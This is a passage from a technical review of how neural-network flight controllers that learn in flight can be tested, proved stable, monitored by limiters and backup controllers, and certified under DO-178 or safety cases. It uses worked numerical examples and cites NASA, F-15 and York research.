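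With Neural-Fly, the drone followed its path more closely than with L1 control or incremental dynamic inversion, even in winds about twice as strong as any in the training data. This is better evidence for using a network than the F-15 flights provide, because the comparison included strong controllers without one. But the researchers had foreseen and recorded this kind of disturbance. Neural-Fly shows that a network can prepare a controller to adapt quickly to new amounts of a known kind of change. A broken wing might produce forces that the network's signals can't represent.

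In the best-known recent flights of neural networks in fighters, the networks did not learn in the air. The Air Force's X-62A, called the VISTA until 2021, began flying in December 2022 under the control of agents trained in simulated combat by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, with safety pilots on board. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an agent that the German company Helsing had trained in simulation.

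Engineers could change the X-62A's agents between flights, but the agents did not learn in flight. The agents chose manoeuvres, and the aircraft's flight control system moved the control surfaces. Their success shows that a network with fixed weights can fly an aircraft through demanding manoeuvres when a pilot is ready to take over. It is not evidence for or against letting a network change its own weights after the aircraft is damaged.

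A frozen network can still respond to damage if it receives recent measurements as well as current ones. In the one-axis aircraft, a fixed formula can calculate the control effect from the last command and the acceleration that followed, then divide the next command by the result. The formula never changes, but the command doubles when the controls lose half their effect. A network can learn a rule like this from thousands of simulated flights with different failures before its developers freeze it.

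A network trained before flight on simulated failures is an alternative to online learning. Engineers can test the version that will fly, and it might respond to damage within a fraction of a second. However, its training covers only the failures that somebody thought to simulate, and its response to any other damage may be wrong.

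## Checking a learning controller before and during flight

A learning network's weights change after testing, so engineers have to check the learning process as well as the initial controller. Before flight, they can run simulations and try to prove from its equations that the controller will behave safely. During flight, they can monitor the network and limit it or switch it off if something looks wrong.

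### How much testing would be enough

Jacklin writes that engineers usually plan simulations by choosing a range for each uncertain quantity, such as weight or airspeed, picking a few values within it, and running every combination. For three quantities with five values each, he gives 243 runs instead of 125, probably because he calculated 3⁵ instead of 5³. He warns that even for a non-adaptive controller, running every combination can be impossible unless the values are so far apart that they leave large gaps untested.

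Learning increases the number of cases to check because the network's weights depend on the order of events. Ten manoeuvres can be flown in more than 3.6 million orders, and each order may leave the network with different weights.

Random tests don't need to cover every combination, because they only estimate how often the controller fails. If a controller fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is exp(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test must be long enough to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

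exp(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ

In the earlier break-even example, the learner had to destroy fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁹ healthy aircraft per flight hour. Showing that it meets this limit takes 3/(5 × 10⁻⁹), or about 600 million, flight hours without a failure. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier would need 200 years to fly that many hours. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 950 million hours.

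*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) estimates that traditional verification would need hundreds of billions of hours of testing. By the same formula, that much testing would demonstrate a failure rate dozens of times lower than the FAA's limit of one in a billion.

Simulators can build up hours much faster. A thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, would simulate 600 million hours in 250 days. But the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft unless the simulator reproduced gusts, sensor faults and pilot reactions so rare that engineers may have no records of them.

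Estimating the benefit of learning takes far fewer tests. If the learner saves 50 of 100 simulated aircraft, its true success rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. Choosing a fair sample of unforeseen damage is again the harder part.

### Searching for failures

Engineers can find more faults in fewer runs if they choose the runs well. Thompson and colleagues did this in the 487 simulations that exposed the invalid outputs in the F-15 research software. They divided the range of each of the eleven controller settings into five parts, then chose runs that covered all 125 combinations of those parts for every group of three settings. Testing every combination of all eleven settings would have taken 5¹¹, or about 49 million, simulations.

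This method is good at finding faults that depend on one, two or three settings, but it can miss faults that depend on four. Four settings have 625 combinations, so 487 runs leave at least 138 untested.

A learning program then looked for settings that made failure more likely. It identified a gain in the conventional roll controller, which the team had varied from 0.1 to 0.6. Fewer than a tenth of the runs with this gain above 0.54 succeeded. But failures were almost as common as successes across the rest of the range, so avoiding high gains would not have solved the problem.

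The team next tried a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. It ran out of memory during its first pass through the control loop, while the networks were learning. Earlier results suggested the fault was in the roll network, so the team recorded that network's inputs when its output became invalid. They gave the model checker only those inputs and the roll network's code, and it traced the fault to the unchecked exponential.

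This combination worked because the simulations narrowed the search enough for the model checker to handle it. It checked the program code generated from the design, which can contain faults even if the controller's equations are correct. But the team had no requirements document for the software, so they could look only for obviously bad results, such as invalid numbers or a very high roll rate, and would have missed a controller that learned the wrong response within those limits.

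Jacklin describes another search tool, RASCLE, which NASA's Langley Research Center was developing. It starts from one simulation and changes the conditions in the direction that reduces stability fastest, so it can reach an unstable region in few runs. This works well if stability declines gradually towards the edge of that region, but the tool may miss a small unstable region if stability drops abruptly at its edge.

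He also suggests testing the learning algorithm by itself on an artificial aircraft model with one known correct answer. Engineers could then add sensor noise and see whether the algorithm still finds that answer. If it failed on such an easy case, they would have good reason to reject it, but success would not show that it can handle 23 interacting weights on a damaged aircraft.

### Proofs by computer

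A model checker can prove that a bad state is unreachable, which no number of tests can do. It needs a finite list of states, but a network's weights vary continuously. Engineers can round each weight to one of a few values, though Jacklin warns that coarse rounding may hide important states. Fine rounding quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten values for each of the 23 weights in the F-15's network give 10²³ combinations, before accounting for the aircraft's motion.

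Computer scientists have used a model checker called Uppaal to prove that a very small neural network would always learn the XOR function within 5,000 units of time and give correct answers from then on. The network had two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The output of XOR is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

A damaged aircraft needs this kind of guarantee, but XOR has only four possible inputs, its correct answers never change, and the deadline was arbitrary. The network's mistakes also didn't affect its later inputs, whereas in an aircraft they would.

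Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, analysed the equations of a neural flight controller closely related to the F-15's. His model covers roll, pitch and yaw rates, with a reference model, dynamic inversion, a conventional controller and a learning network. For each axis, the tracking error e obeys

ė = −K_p e − K_i ∫e dt + m

K_p and K_i are the conventional controller's gains. The last term, m, is the network's error, which is its output minus the output that would exactly cancel the damage.

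Tiwari first proved that if m always stays between −1 and 1, the error keeps returning to that range too. This holds for any network inputs, starting weights or type of damage. The proof uses a quantity like those in Lyapunov proofs:

V = e² + b(∫e dt)²

Tiwari fixed all of the formula except the number b, so a computer only had to find a suitable value for b. He calls the method "bounded" because it restricts the search in this way.

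If b equals K_i, two terms cancel and V changes at the rate −2K_p e² + 2em. With Tiwari's roll gain of K_p ≈ 4.95, V falls by at least 7.9 per second whenever the error is larger than 1. V can't fall below zero, so the error must eventually return to 1. If the error starts at 3 with nothing accumulated, V starts at 9 and the error returns to 1 within little more than a second. The Lyapunov proof for the one-gain example gave no such time limit.

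Tiwari's published value of b is 10, although the gains in his paper require 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw. He may have rounded the gains for the computation. The first result still holds with the correct values.

The assumption about m is a more serious weakness. It amounts to assuming that the network already cancels most of the effect of the damage, which is what the learning is supposed to achieve. The proof doesn't use the learning rule. With the network switched off, m is the effect of the damage, and the error still returns if that effect is no larger than 1. The proof therefore shows that the conventional controller can tolerate a limited disturbance, with or without a network.

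A second proof dropped the bound on m and showed that the error keeps returning to about 22 per cent of the network's mistake or less, at least in the limit of a long time. Tiwari had tried to prove this without the qualification "in the limit", but the computer found no value of b that worked, because V might fall more and more slowly.

Only the third proof included the learning rule. Tiwari assumed that the damage and the network's inputs stayed constant, and showed that the system then settles whatever constant values the inputs take. He considered constant damage a reasonable assumption but constant inputs a strong one. The inputs are constant only if the pilot's commands and the aircraft's motion are steady, so the proof does not cover pilot-induced oscillations. The model also leaves out delay, which made fast learning unstable in the one-gain example.

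Tiwari's analysis was more useful for finding a weakness in an indirect adaptive controller that used recursive least squares, an algorithm that updates its estimate of the aircraft's parameters after each measurement. The algorithm starts from an estimate of zero. If the aircraft moves only in ways that make the true parameters' combined effect zero, that estimate fits the data perfectly and never changes. In Tiwari's test, when random variation of 0.1 per cent was added to the data, the estimate improved slowly and was still 10 per cent wrong after 10,000 steps, which would take more than two minutes at the F-15's 80 steps per second.

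He found almost this situation in a simulated aircraft with a damaged left wing. Multiplying the data by a large constant, which gave it more weight against the starting estimate, made the algorithm learn faster. Engineers could use this result directly, whereas the three proofs depend on assumptions that a real emergency may violate.

### Frozen and changing weights

Computer proofs are more practical for frozen networks. In one common type of network, each neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and passes the sum on when it is positive. A network with 50 such neurons can have up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, patterns of active and inactive neurons, so verification programs try to rule out large groups of patterns at once. Rowanhill and colleagues report progress on increasingly complex neural controllers but still call the techniques immature. In the worst case, verification time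 grows exponentially with network size.

A proof for a frozen network covers only one set of weights, so a network that updates its weights 80 times a second would need a proof that covers every set it might reach. A limit on the output is easy to prove when the network is a plain weighted sum. If six inputs stay between −1 and 1 and every weight stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the output can never exceed 3. But this limits only the size of the network's correction, and a correction within the limit may still make the aircraft oscillate.

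Another approach is to choose a learner that is easier to check. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) deals with a controller for aircraft in the European certification class for large aeroplanes. The controller fits a simple linear model of the aircraft during flight and uses reinforcement learning to choose commands. Because it had to be verified, its designers preferred a few parameters that engineers can interpret. The team has flown it, apparently the first flight of an automatic flight controller that uses reinforcement learning in the air. The controller learns online, but it differs from the large general-purpose network in the original adaptation argument.

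Jacklin saw two options if engineers can't show that an adaptive controller is reliable in every condition. They can reduce what it is required to do, which makes the tests more specific but also makes the controller less useful against unforeseen damage. Or they can let it fly with tools that continuously monitor its performance.

### Error bars on the network's output

NASA's confidence tool estimates how uncertain the network's output is at each moment. Gupta and Schumann explain in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* that the tool calculates an error bar from the network's weights and the history of its training data. The correct output should lie within the bar with 95 per cent probability.

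The tool uses Bayesian statistics, which treat each weight as a range of plausible values instead of a single number. A network with one weight shows the principle. Suppose the output is wx, and before any training the uncertainty in w, measured as a standard deviation, is σ₀ = 1. Suppose also that each training example has random noise with a standard deviation of s = 0.1. After training, the uncertainty σ_w is given by

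1/σ_w² = 1/σ₀² + (sum of x²)/s²

More data and larger inputs reduce the uncertainty. The tool then has to convert the uncertainty in the weight into uncertainty in the output:

σ_y² = s² + x²σ_w²

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent error bar extends about 1.96σ_y either side of the output. For an input of x = 1, it changes with training like this:

| Training so far | Uncertainty in the weight | Error bar |
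|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | ±2.0 |
| Three small movements, x = 0.1 | 0.50 | ±1.0 |
| One full movement, x = 1 | 0.10 | ±0.28 |

A wide error bar means that many different network weights still fit the data, possibly because the pilot has barely moved the stick. One large stick movement reduces the uncertainty more than three small ones.

A narrow bar does not prove that the network is right, because in this simple calculation the width depends on how much data the network has seen, and the formula wx might not suit the damage. After an hour of normal flight the bar would be very narrow, and it would stay narrow after a wing broke unless the calculation gave less weight to data from before the damage or allowed for larger errors.

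Gupta and Schumann tested the tool on three simulated F-15 flights. On the healthy aircraft, the bar widened slightly when the pilot moved the stick, then narrowed as the network settled. In the other two, a control surface jammed at a different angle each time, and the network's output grew and the bar became much wider. One of these aircraft was close to its stability limit, and its network's output showed large waves with a very wide bar around them. Gupta and colleagues later simulated a canard failure. The bar widened sharply after the failure, then narrowed as further stick movements trained the network.

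The tool therefore gave sensible results in these cases, and its designers intended it for both testing and monitoring in flight. But four simulations can't show how often it would give a false alarm or miss a dangerous network. Using it as an automatic switch is also a problem because the bar is widest just after a failure, when the network has the most to learn and the aircraft may need it most. Disconnecting the network at that point would stop it before learning could help, but waiting for the bar to narrow could leave a dangerous network in control.

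*Consistency monitoring of Adaptive Controllers using Bayesian linear regression* presents another kind of monitor, which predicts the adaptive controller's output from recent flight data and checks for departures from the prediction. It can detect unusual behaviour, but it may also flag a correct response to sudden damage, because that response is unusual too.

Jacklin describes a tool that NASA developed to measure stability margins during tests of the X-38, a prototype spacecraft for returning crews to Earth. The tool added small oscillations to the elevator and rudder commands and calculated the margins from the vehicle's response. The results agreed well with simulation, and Jacklin suggests extending the method to adaptive controllers. But a single oscillation at one radian per second lasts more than six seconds, so the tool would be better at checking a network that has settled than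 at catching a bad one just after a failure.

Engineers often check a critical calculation by having a second program do it differently and comparing the answers. Jacklin points out that with learning controllers, two sound programs may reach the same result in different ways. If they differ before reaching it, that doesn't show that either is faulty.

### The F-15's safety monitors

The F-15 team relied on monitors that worked without information about what the network had learned. According to Bosworth, the main control laws ran on four redundant channels and met the highest class of software standards, while the network ran on one channel under the next class down. The monitors ran on the trusted computers, so a fault in the network's computer could not disable them.

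The first monitor checked the aircraft's speed, height, attitude, accelerations and other measurements. If any left its permitted range, the flight computer disconnected the network. For instance, the angle of attack had to stay between −4 and 12 degrees.

In simulation, this monitor acted too late. Larson and colleagues made the network suddenly command maximum pitch-up and hold it. The monitor disconnected the network at 6g, but the aircraft was already moving so fast that the load peaked at about 10.5g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor didn't act.

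The team therefore added a floating limiter, which checks the network's command before the aircraft has time to respond. The limiter places a slowly moving window around the command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. If the command keeps going in one direction, it reaches the edge, and the limiter slows it to the speed of the window, stops the network's learning and starts a timer. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disconnects the network.

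The limiter kept the peak in the pitch test to about 2.3g. In another simulation, with a canard failure, the same kind of fault produced 11g without the limiter and put more than twice the design load on the forward fuselage. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5g and the load stayed below 80 per cent of the design limit.

A sudden, lasting command can also be the right response to damage. To allow for this, the team made the window tight before a simulated failure and loosened it afterwards. In the mildest case, the permitted drift in the pitch command was 50 times higher just after the failure and 90 times higher once the aircraft had settled. The flight computer had created the failure, so it already had the information needed to set when the window loosened and by how much. After real damage, an aircraft would need a failure detector to supply that information.

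Even with these settings, the limiter sometimes disconnected the network too early in simulation, usually in the largest stabilator and canard failures. This happened less often when the team replaced the scripted stick movements with recordings of a real pilot, who compensated for the failure. Bosworth reports that the only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive stick movements, which a pilot in a real emergency might well make.

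The earlier dynamic inversion example shows why any fixed limit is a compromise. After the damage, the network needed a correction of size 10 to restore the acceleration to 4. With a limit of 5, the damaged aircraft reaches only 1.5, which is still better than the −1 it would get without the network. On a healthy aircraft, a faulty network with the same limit could change the acceleration from 4 to −1. Raising the limit to 10 would allow full recovery from the damage, but the same fault could then push the healthy aircraft to −6.

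### Handing over to a trusted controller

The F-15 arrangement resembles Simplex, a general design for using a controller that nobody can fully verify. The untrusted controller normally flies the aircraft, and a monitor switches to a trusted backup controller before the aircraft reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. Engineers must verify the backup and the monitor thoroughly but can verify the untrusted controller less strictly.

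Suppose an aircraft must not bank beyond 60 degrees and is rolling towards that limit at 20 degrees per second. The backup can reduce the roll rate by 40 degrees per second each second, so it can stop the roll in half a second, during which the aircraft rolls another 5 degrees. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup by 55 degrees, or slightly earlier to allow for delay.

This calculation doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it works for both frozen and learning networks. That is the main attraction of run-time assurance, the class of designs that keep a system safe by checking or changing its commands during operation.

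*Proposed Real Time Performance Evaluation of Two Types of Adaptive Neural Network* (2004) suggested switching between a neural and a conventional controller according to measured performance, partly because it is difficult to prove that a learning rule is stable. This works well if both controllers can fly the aircraft. After severe damage, the monitor can measure only the controller in use, so it would have to predict how well the other would perform, and the damage may have made that prediction wrong.

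Rowanhill and colleagues studied a newer method that filters commands instead of switching controllers. The filter passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. In the bank-angle example, an aircraft at 50 degrees has 10 degrees left in which to stop rolling before it reaches the 60-degree limit. The filter could let the network increase the roll rate to about 28 degrees per second, the fastest rate at which the aircraft could still stop in time. A Simplex monitor would leave the network in full control until the last moment and then remove all its control.

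The filter needs a formula, called a control barrier function, for each safety limit. Engineers must also show that the filter can satisfy all the limits at once, since the best way to avoid one danger could lead to another. Rowanhill and colleagues list the evidence this would require, including a valid model of the vehicle, limits on outside disturbances, and known control rates and delays. They did not test the system on an aircraft, and they note that the filter prevents only the hazards that engineers have written down as limits.

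Monitors can greatly reduce testing because an accident then requires both a dangerous fault in the network and a monitor that fails to stop it. If engineers flew the network for 300,000 hours without a dangerous fault, they could be 95 per cent confident that such faults occur less than once in 100,000 hours. If they deliberately inserted 6,000 faults and the monitor stopped every one, they could be equally confident that it misses fewer than one in 2,000. Together these limits give an accident rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would otherwise take 600 million hours of testing to show.

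Confidence in the combined result is slightly lower, at roughly 90 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the inserted faults resemble those that would occur in service. This is difficult to check, but relying on it is far better than needing centuries of flying.

### When the backup cannot fly the aircraft

The case for Simplex depends on having a backup controller that works, but the adaptation argument is about aircraft that the existing controller could not keep flying safely. If the backup is that same controller, switching to it cannot save the aircraft.

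| Aircraft | Network | Result if the monitor disconnects it |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Faulty | The backup saves the aircraft |
| Healthy | Working | The backup flies the aircraft normally |
| Too damaged for the backup | Working | The aircraft is lost |
| Too damaged for the backup | Faulty | The aircraft is probably lost either way |

If an aircraft is too damaged for the backup controller to fly it, disconnecting the network can do harm but almost no good. None of the F-15's simulated failures was this severe.

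Filters have the same weakness. If damage halves the control effect in the bank-angle example, stopping the roll takes 10 degrees instead of 5, and a monitor that still intervenes at 55 degrees lets the aircraft reach 65. A larger safety margin would help with this loss, but engineers would again have to decide in advance how much damage to allow for. Rowanhill and colleagues' argument requires a verified model of the vehicle, so it no longer applies once damage makes the model wrong.

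Supporters of monitors can reply that protecting healthy aircraft is enough to justify them. Suppose that learning saves 5 × 10⁻⁹ aircraft per hour, as in the break-even example, but without a monitor destroys 2 × 10⁻⁸ healthy ones, four times as many as it saves. With a monitor that stops 99 per cent of the dangerous faults on healthy aircraft, but wrongly disconnects the network in a fifth of the cases where it would have saved a damaged one, the number destroyed per hour falls to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the number saved to 4 × 10⁻⁹. The system then saves 20 aircraft for each one it destroys.

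This is a good reason to carry a monitor. It leaves the damaged aircraft dependent on a network that nobody has been able to verify, and the result could change completely if the monitor disconnected the network in nearly every severe failure. This is a concern because the early disconnections in the F-15 simulations were concentrated in the largest failures.

Designers could use a more capable backup, such as the sliding mode controller that pilots flew in the simulated El Al emergency, so that the monitor can switch to a safer controller after many kinds of damage. But the more damage the backup can handle, the less often the network is needed to save the aircraft. If the backup is good enough, the simplest solution is to use it all the time and leave out the network.

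The monitor could also stop the learning without removing what the network has learned. The F-15's limiter did this briefly before it disconnected the network. In the one-gain example, a controller that has learned the correct gain of 2 could save that value while the errors are small. If the gain later drifted to 3, the monitor could restore the saved value instead of returning to the original gain of 1. But the saved value is right only for similar conditions. If the aircraft slows to 70 per cent of its speed to land, the control effect roughly halves again and the correct gain becomes about 4.

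Engineers could also update the monitor's model from measurements of the damaged aircraft. The monitor could then recalculate how much room the aircraft needs to stop a roll. But its decisions would then depend on online learning too, and a bad estimate could cause errors in both the controller and the monitor. Engineers could reduce this risk by giving the monitor its own sensors and a much simpler model, perhaps one that estimates only how fast the aircraft can stop rolling. They would still have to show that this estimate becomes reliable before the monitor needs to act.

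## Certification rules and safety arguments

A regulator has to decide whether the evidence from simulations, proofs and monitors is good enough to trust a learning controller with passengers. For software in American civil aircraft, the decision usually depends on DO-178, guidelines from RTCA, a private association of more than 250 aeronautical organisations. In 2008, Jacklin examined the 1992 edition, DO-178B. The FAA told manufacturers to follow it or to show in some other way that their software was airworthy. Jacklin wrote that engineers generally treated the guidelines as requirements because nobody had defined another way.

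### What DO-178 asks for

DO-178B describes the plans, records and checks that a well-run software project should produce. It specifies that requirements should be testable, for example on accuracy and timing. If a late test reveals a badly written requirement, the developers have to repeat the design, coding and testing.

For the most critical software, testers also have to show that they have exercised the logic of the code. For an instruction such as "if the wheels are down and the speed is low, allow full rudder", they must show that each of the two conditions can change the result by itself. This check is demanding for ordinary control software, which contains many such decisions, but it reveals little about a learning network. The weighted sum in the F-15's network contains no decisions, so a single test runs every line of it, whatever the weights are.

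Jacklin grouped the guidelines into 25 topics and marked six as harder for adaptive software:

- the performance requirements
- the detailed software requirements
- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the certification plan
- the records of the software's life cycle

The certification plan and the records are harder partly because they depend on the other four topics. Jacklin thought the remaining 19 topics, such as coding standards, version control and problem reports, were no harder than for any other flight software.

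Jacklin may have been too optimistic about two of the 19. One is the document that traces the design back to the requirements. A developer can trace the code of a learning rule this way, but the FAA later conceded that nobody can trace a network's weights. The other is the safety assessment, which lists every way the software can fail. Jacklin noted only that it would be more complex. But when the F-15's network drove Pilot B into an oscillation, the code was doing what its designers had written, so an analyst looking for software faults would have found none to list.

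### Requirements for damage nobody foresaw

Requirements are the hardest of the six topics, because the test cases and the verification plan both depend on them. For a conventional controller, an engineer can specify gain and phase margins. Jacklin wrote that designers of adaptive controllers know their requirements only "notionally" and lack agreed measures for them. They even have to decide whether the controller should always be active or only after the pilot switches it on.

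For the one-gain aircraft from the earlier examples, whether the controller meets such a requirement depends on the damage and the size of the stick movement. Suppose the stick is at r = 1, the target is 5 degrees per second, and the roll rate must reach 4.5 within three seconds of the start of learning. With γ = 0.2, the controller just meets this requirement if damage has halved the control effect. If three-quarters of the control effect has gone, the roll rate is 3.1 after three seconds and takes about 7.5 seconds to reach 4.5. With a small stick movement of r = 0.1, even the half-damaged aircraft needs more than five minutes to reach 90% of its target.

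The requirement therefore has to state which losses and which stick movements it covers. This is still better than a list of failures, because a range such as "any loss up to half" covers infinitely many cases. But such a range covers only one form of damage, and does not cover, for example, wing damage that makes the aircraft roll whenever the nose rises.

Engineers could instead specify the result without specifying the damage, for example by requiring that the pilot can always return and land. No controller could meet this requirement if the aircraft lost a wing, so someone has to define in advance which damage is severe enough to be exempt. The F-15 team specified this kind of result, that the aircraft should respond like an undamaged one, but the network did not achieve it after the largest canard failures.

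### The case for the existing rules

According to Jacklin, some developers of airborne software disagree that there is a gap, arguing that the methods they already use for non-adaptive software can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues report that an engineer named Santhanam answered one common objection, that software in service must behave as it did in testing, by pointing out that adaptive software is deterministic.

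Santhanam is right. Engineers can replay a recorded flight and reproduce exactly what the network learned, which would help them investigate an accident. But they cannot predict the inputs on a future flight. Jacklin and colleagues concluded that the real problem was showing that learning converges repeatably, quickly enough and without becoming unstable.

Jacklin replied that the developers could certainly write all the documents. But DO-178B has no measure of whether a plan for testing a learning controller is adequate. The FAA judges that together with a designated engineering representative, a specialist who works out the certification process with the agency. They can compare a plan for ordinary software with earlier ones that worked, but they had no earlier plans to use for learning controllers because the FAA had never certified one. The developers may therefore be right about the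 wording of the guidelines and still be unable to get a controller approved.

Jacklin warned that a Lyapunov stability proof may fail to convince a certification authority because most engineers do not easily follow such proofs. He expected simulation to be more persuasive, since DO-178B already allows credit for it and some failures, such as a broken wing, are too dangerous to test in flight. The developer would then have to prove that the simulator was accurate enough. Jacklin also complained that researchers could not compare adaptive controllers because they had no common simulation models.

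Jacklin saw a more modest way forward in an autopilot on small Cirrus aircraft. Its wing-leveling button can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. The FAA certified this function as part of the autopilot, which is a tool for the pilot, rather than as an automatic adaptive controller. Jacklin suggested that a learning controller might qualify for a less strict safety category if the pilot had to switch it on. This would help with certification, but the crew would have to react quickly.

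In 2006, Jacklin hoped that DO-178C, which RTCA was still writing, might address adaptive systems. RTCA published the standard in 2011 with supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, but none on learning.

### Arguing from the product

A safety case gives a developer more freedom than a standard such as DO-178B. Under the standard, the regulator specifies the evidence, and everyone assumes that software with that evidence is safe. In a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and must explain why it shows that the system is safe. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argued that standards work well in conservative fields, where committees have time to build the lessons of old systems into the rules. He expected them to work less well where engineers innovate faster than the committees can learn.

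Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) at the University of York tried to work out what a safety case for adaptive flight control would look like. In their report for NASA, *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, they began by separating a network's program code from what the network has learned. They described the code, which they called the "engine", as an interpreter for a set of learned rules. A team could develop the engine to the strictest level of DO-178B and prove that it had done so, but without evidence about the rules, nobody would know what the controller would do.

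The one-gain controller illustrates the distinction. Its engine is two lines, one that multiplies the stick position by k and one that updates k. An inspector can check both in a few minutes. The aircraft's behaviour depends on whether k is 1, 2 or 16, which inspection cannot reveal before the flight. The distinction also applies to frozen networks, but their testers can examine the same rules that the aircraft will carry.

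Alexander and colleagues concluded that the argument had to be mainly about the product and its behaviour, supported by evidence about the development process. They divided an aircraft's possible behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe regions. They assumed that adaptation is valuable because it makes the unsafe region smaller. Their central principle is that it must do so "without any increase in risk". This principle is stricter than the break-even rule because it rules out a learner that saves five aircraft but destroys three.

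One of their proposed arguments is that the adaptive system is at least as safe as a conventional one. It needs support for each region, and NASA's flight tests already provide some relevant evidence:

| Claim | Evidence from flight |
|---|---|
| A healthy aircraft behaves as it would with a conventional controller | True of the F-15 in a small number of flights. The most complex adaptive version on the F/A-18 made the healthy aircraft worse |
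| So does an aircraft with damage that the conventional controller can handle | False for Generation 2. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B's fine-tracking rating went from 3 without the network to 7 for roll with it |
| The adaptive system is safe in some cases where the conventional one is not | Not tested on the F-15, which stayed flyable without the network in every failure |

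Alexander and colleagues used "behaves as it would" to mean close enough to make no material difference to safe flight, and a growing oscillation does make a material difference. Generation 2a might support the second claim better, but the team had redesigned it around a frozen stabilator.

The York group's other argument uses the British principle that a developer should reduce risk to as low a level as is reasonably practicable. Under this argument, the developer must show, among other things, that only adaptive techniques can provide the benefit. That would be difficult after the simulated El Al flights, in which pilots used a sliding mode controller that did not learn and had no information about what had failed.

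To support any claim about the unsafe region, the group proposed simulating "damage hypotheses" that the conventional controller cannot survive. They then asked NASA whether it had any guidance on defining or validating such hypotheses. The safety case therefore has the same difficulty as the requirements. But it requires the developer to write the hypotheses down, where a regulator can dispute them, while in a DO-178 project they might only be implicit in the choice of test cases.

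The group also suggested measuring how much of the unsafe region the learner recovers. Suppose the conventional controller works until damage has removed 50 per cent of the control effect, and no controller could work after a loss of 80 per cent. A learner that works up to a loss of 70 per cent has recovered two-thirds of the region between those limits. Alexander and colleagues doubted that damage to a real aircraft would fit such a simple scale, since it varies in kind as well as amount.

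### Learning before and after delivery

The York argument is much simpler for a network that finishes learning before it enters service. The developer validates the controller and verifies that the software matches it, perhaps with ordinary DO-178B evidence. Alexander and colleagues mention a proposal for a network that would estimate how much fuel is in an aircraft's tanks. Its developers planned to compare the estimates with the true amount during training, and to control the training statistically so that they could put an upper limit on the error.

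For online learning, the developer also has to show that learning does not make the safe regions less safe and that it cannot damage the code for normal control. The York group thought online learning was harder to assure but more likely to be useful after extensive damage, because it responds to the damage that has actually happened. They called this a hypothesis and had not investigated it, so their work on a safety case assumed a mild form of the adaptation argument.

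They also acknowledged that their work was tentative. Safety engineers normally find good patterns of argument by studying successful safety cases. Adaptive flight control had none, so the group worked from first principles and thought it very unlikely that all their patterns would survive.

Kurd and Kelly, also at York, had earlier set out four criteria that a safety case for any neural network should meet. They intended the criteria to cover most types of network:

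1. The network performs the function it is supposed to perform, or a safe part of it.
2. Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
3. It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside a specified set.
4. It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria are sensible for a network with a known task, but a controller for unforeseen damage has trouble with each of them. Nobody can write down the function it should perform after the damage. Damage may also produce sensor readings outside any set the designers specified. Kurd and Kelly wanted the network either to suppress such inputs or to stay safe despite them, but if it suppresses them, it ignores the data it has to learn from.

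The requirement for repeatable behaviour conflicts most sharply with adaptation. Kurd and Kelly explained that learning must not spoil a previously valid response. In the one-gain example, the healthy aircraft needs a command of 1 when r = 1, and the damaged aircraft needs 2, so an adaptive controller has to abandon the old response. Its designers could correctly reply that the damage made the old response invalid, but they would then need a way to tell valid responses from invalid ones on an aircraft that nobody has analysed.

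The ban on hazardous outputs is the most promising of the four, because a designer can limit what a network commands without knowing what it has learned. Alexander and colleagues reported that a later network by Kurd, Kelly and Austin used this approach, assuring the bounds on its behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Alexander and colleagues also noted that a limit on each control surface might stop the network from using the unusual combination of movements that would save the aircraft. They preferred limits on the motion of the whole aircraft, but said they were not competent to judge whether a computer could predict that motion well enough.

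### Moving part of the check into flight

Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, considered software that prevents loss of control in aircraft. Such software runs only in rare emergencies and must not cause new ones. Rushby observed that it moves some adaptation from the design office to the aircraft. He accepted that engineers could not complete verification on the ground, and proposed moving some of it to the aircraft as well, an approach he called "just-in-time certification".

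A stability proof that is impossible before flight could become possible after damage occurs. In the one-gain example, no one can prove before flight that the controller is stable for every control effect, because it is unstable when the control works backwards. Suppose the aircraft measures its control effect after the damage and finds that it is between 4 and 6. With the stick held at r = 1, a delay of 0.05 seconds and γ = 2, the loop is stable for any positive control effect up to about 20. An onboard computer could instantly confirm that the measured range is safe. It has to consider only the damage that occurred, so nobody needs to have foreseen it.

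The in-flight check answers part of the objection, but engineers still have to decide before the flight which properties the computer should check. The check is also only as good as the measurement and the form of the equations behind it. If damage adds a new term to the equations, the aircraft could pass the check and still be destroyed. If the check fails, the aircraft also needs a better option than continuing unchanged, and the conventional controller may already be useless.

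The proposal still has an advantage over certifying the learner directly. The checking program can be small and stay the same throughout the flight, so its developers can verify it as ordinary software.

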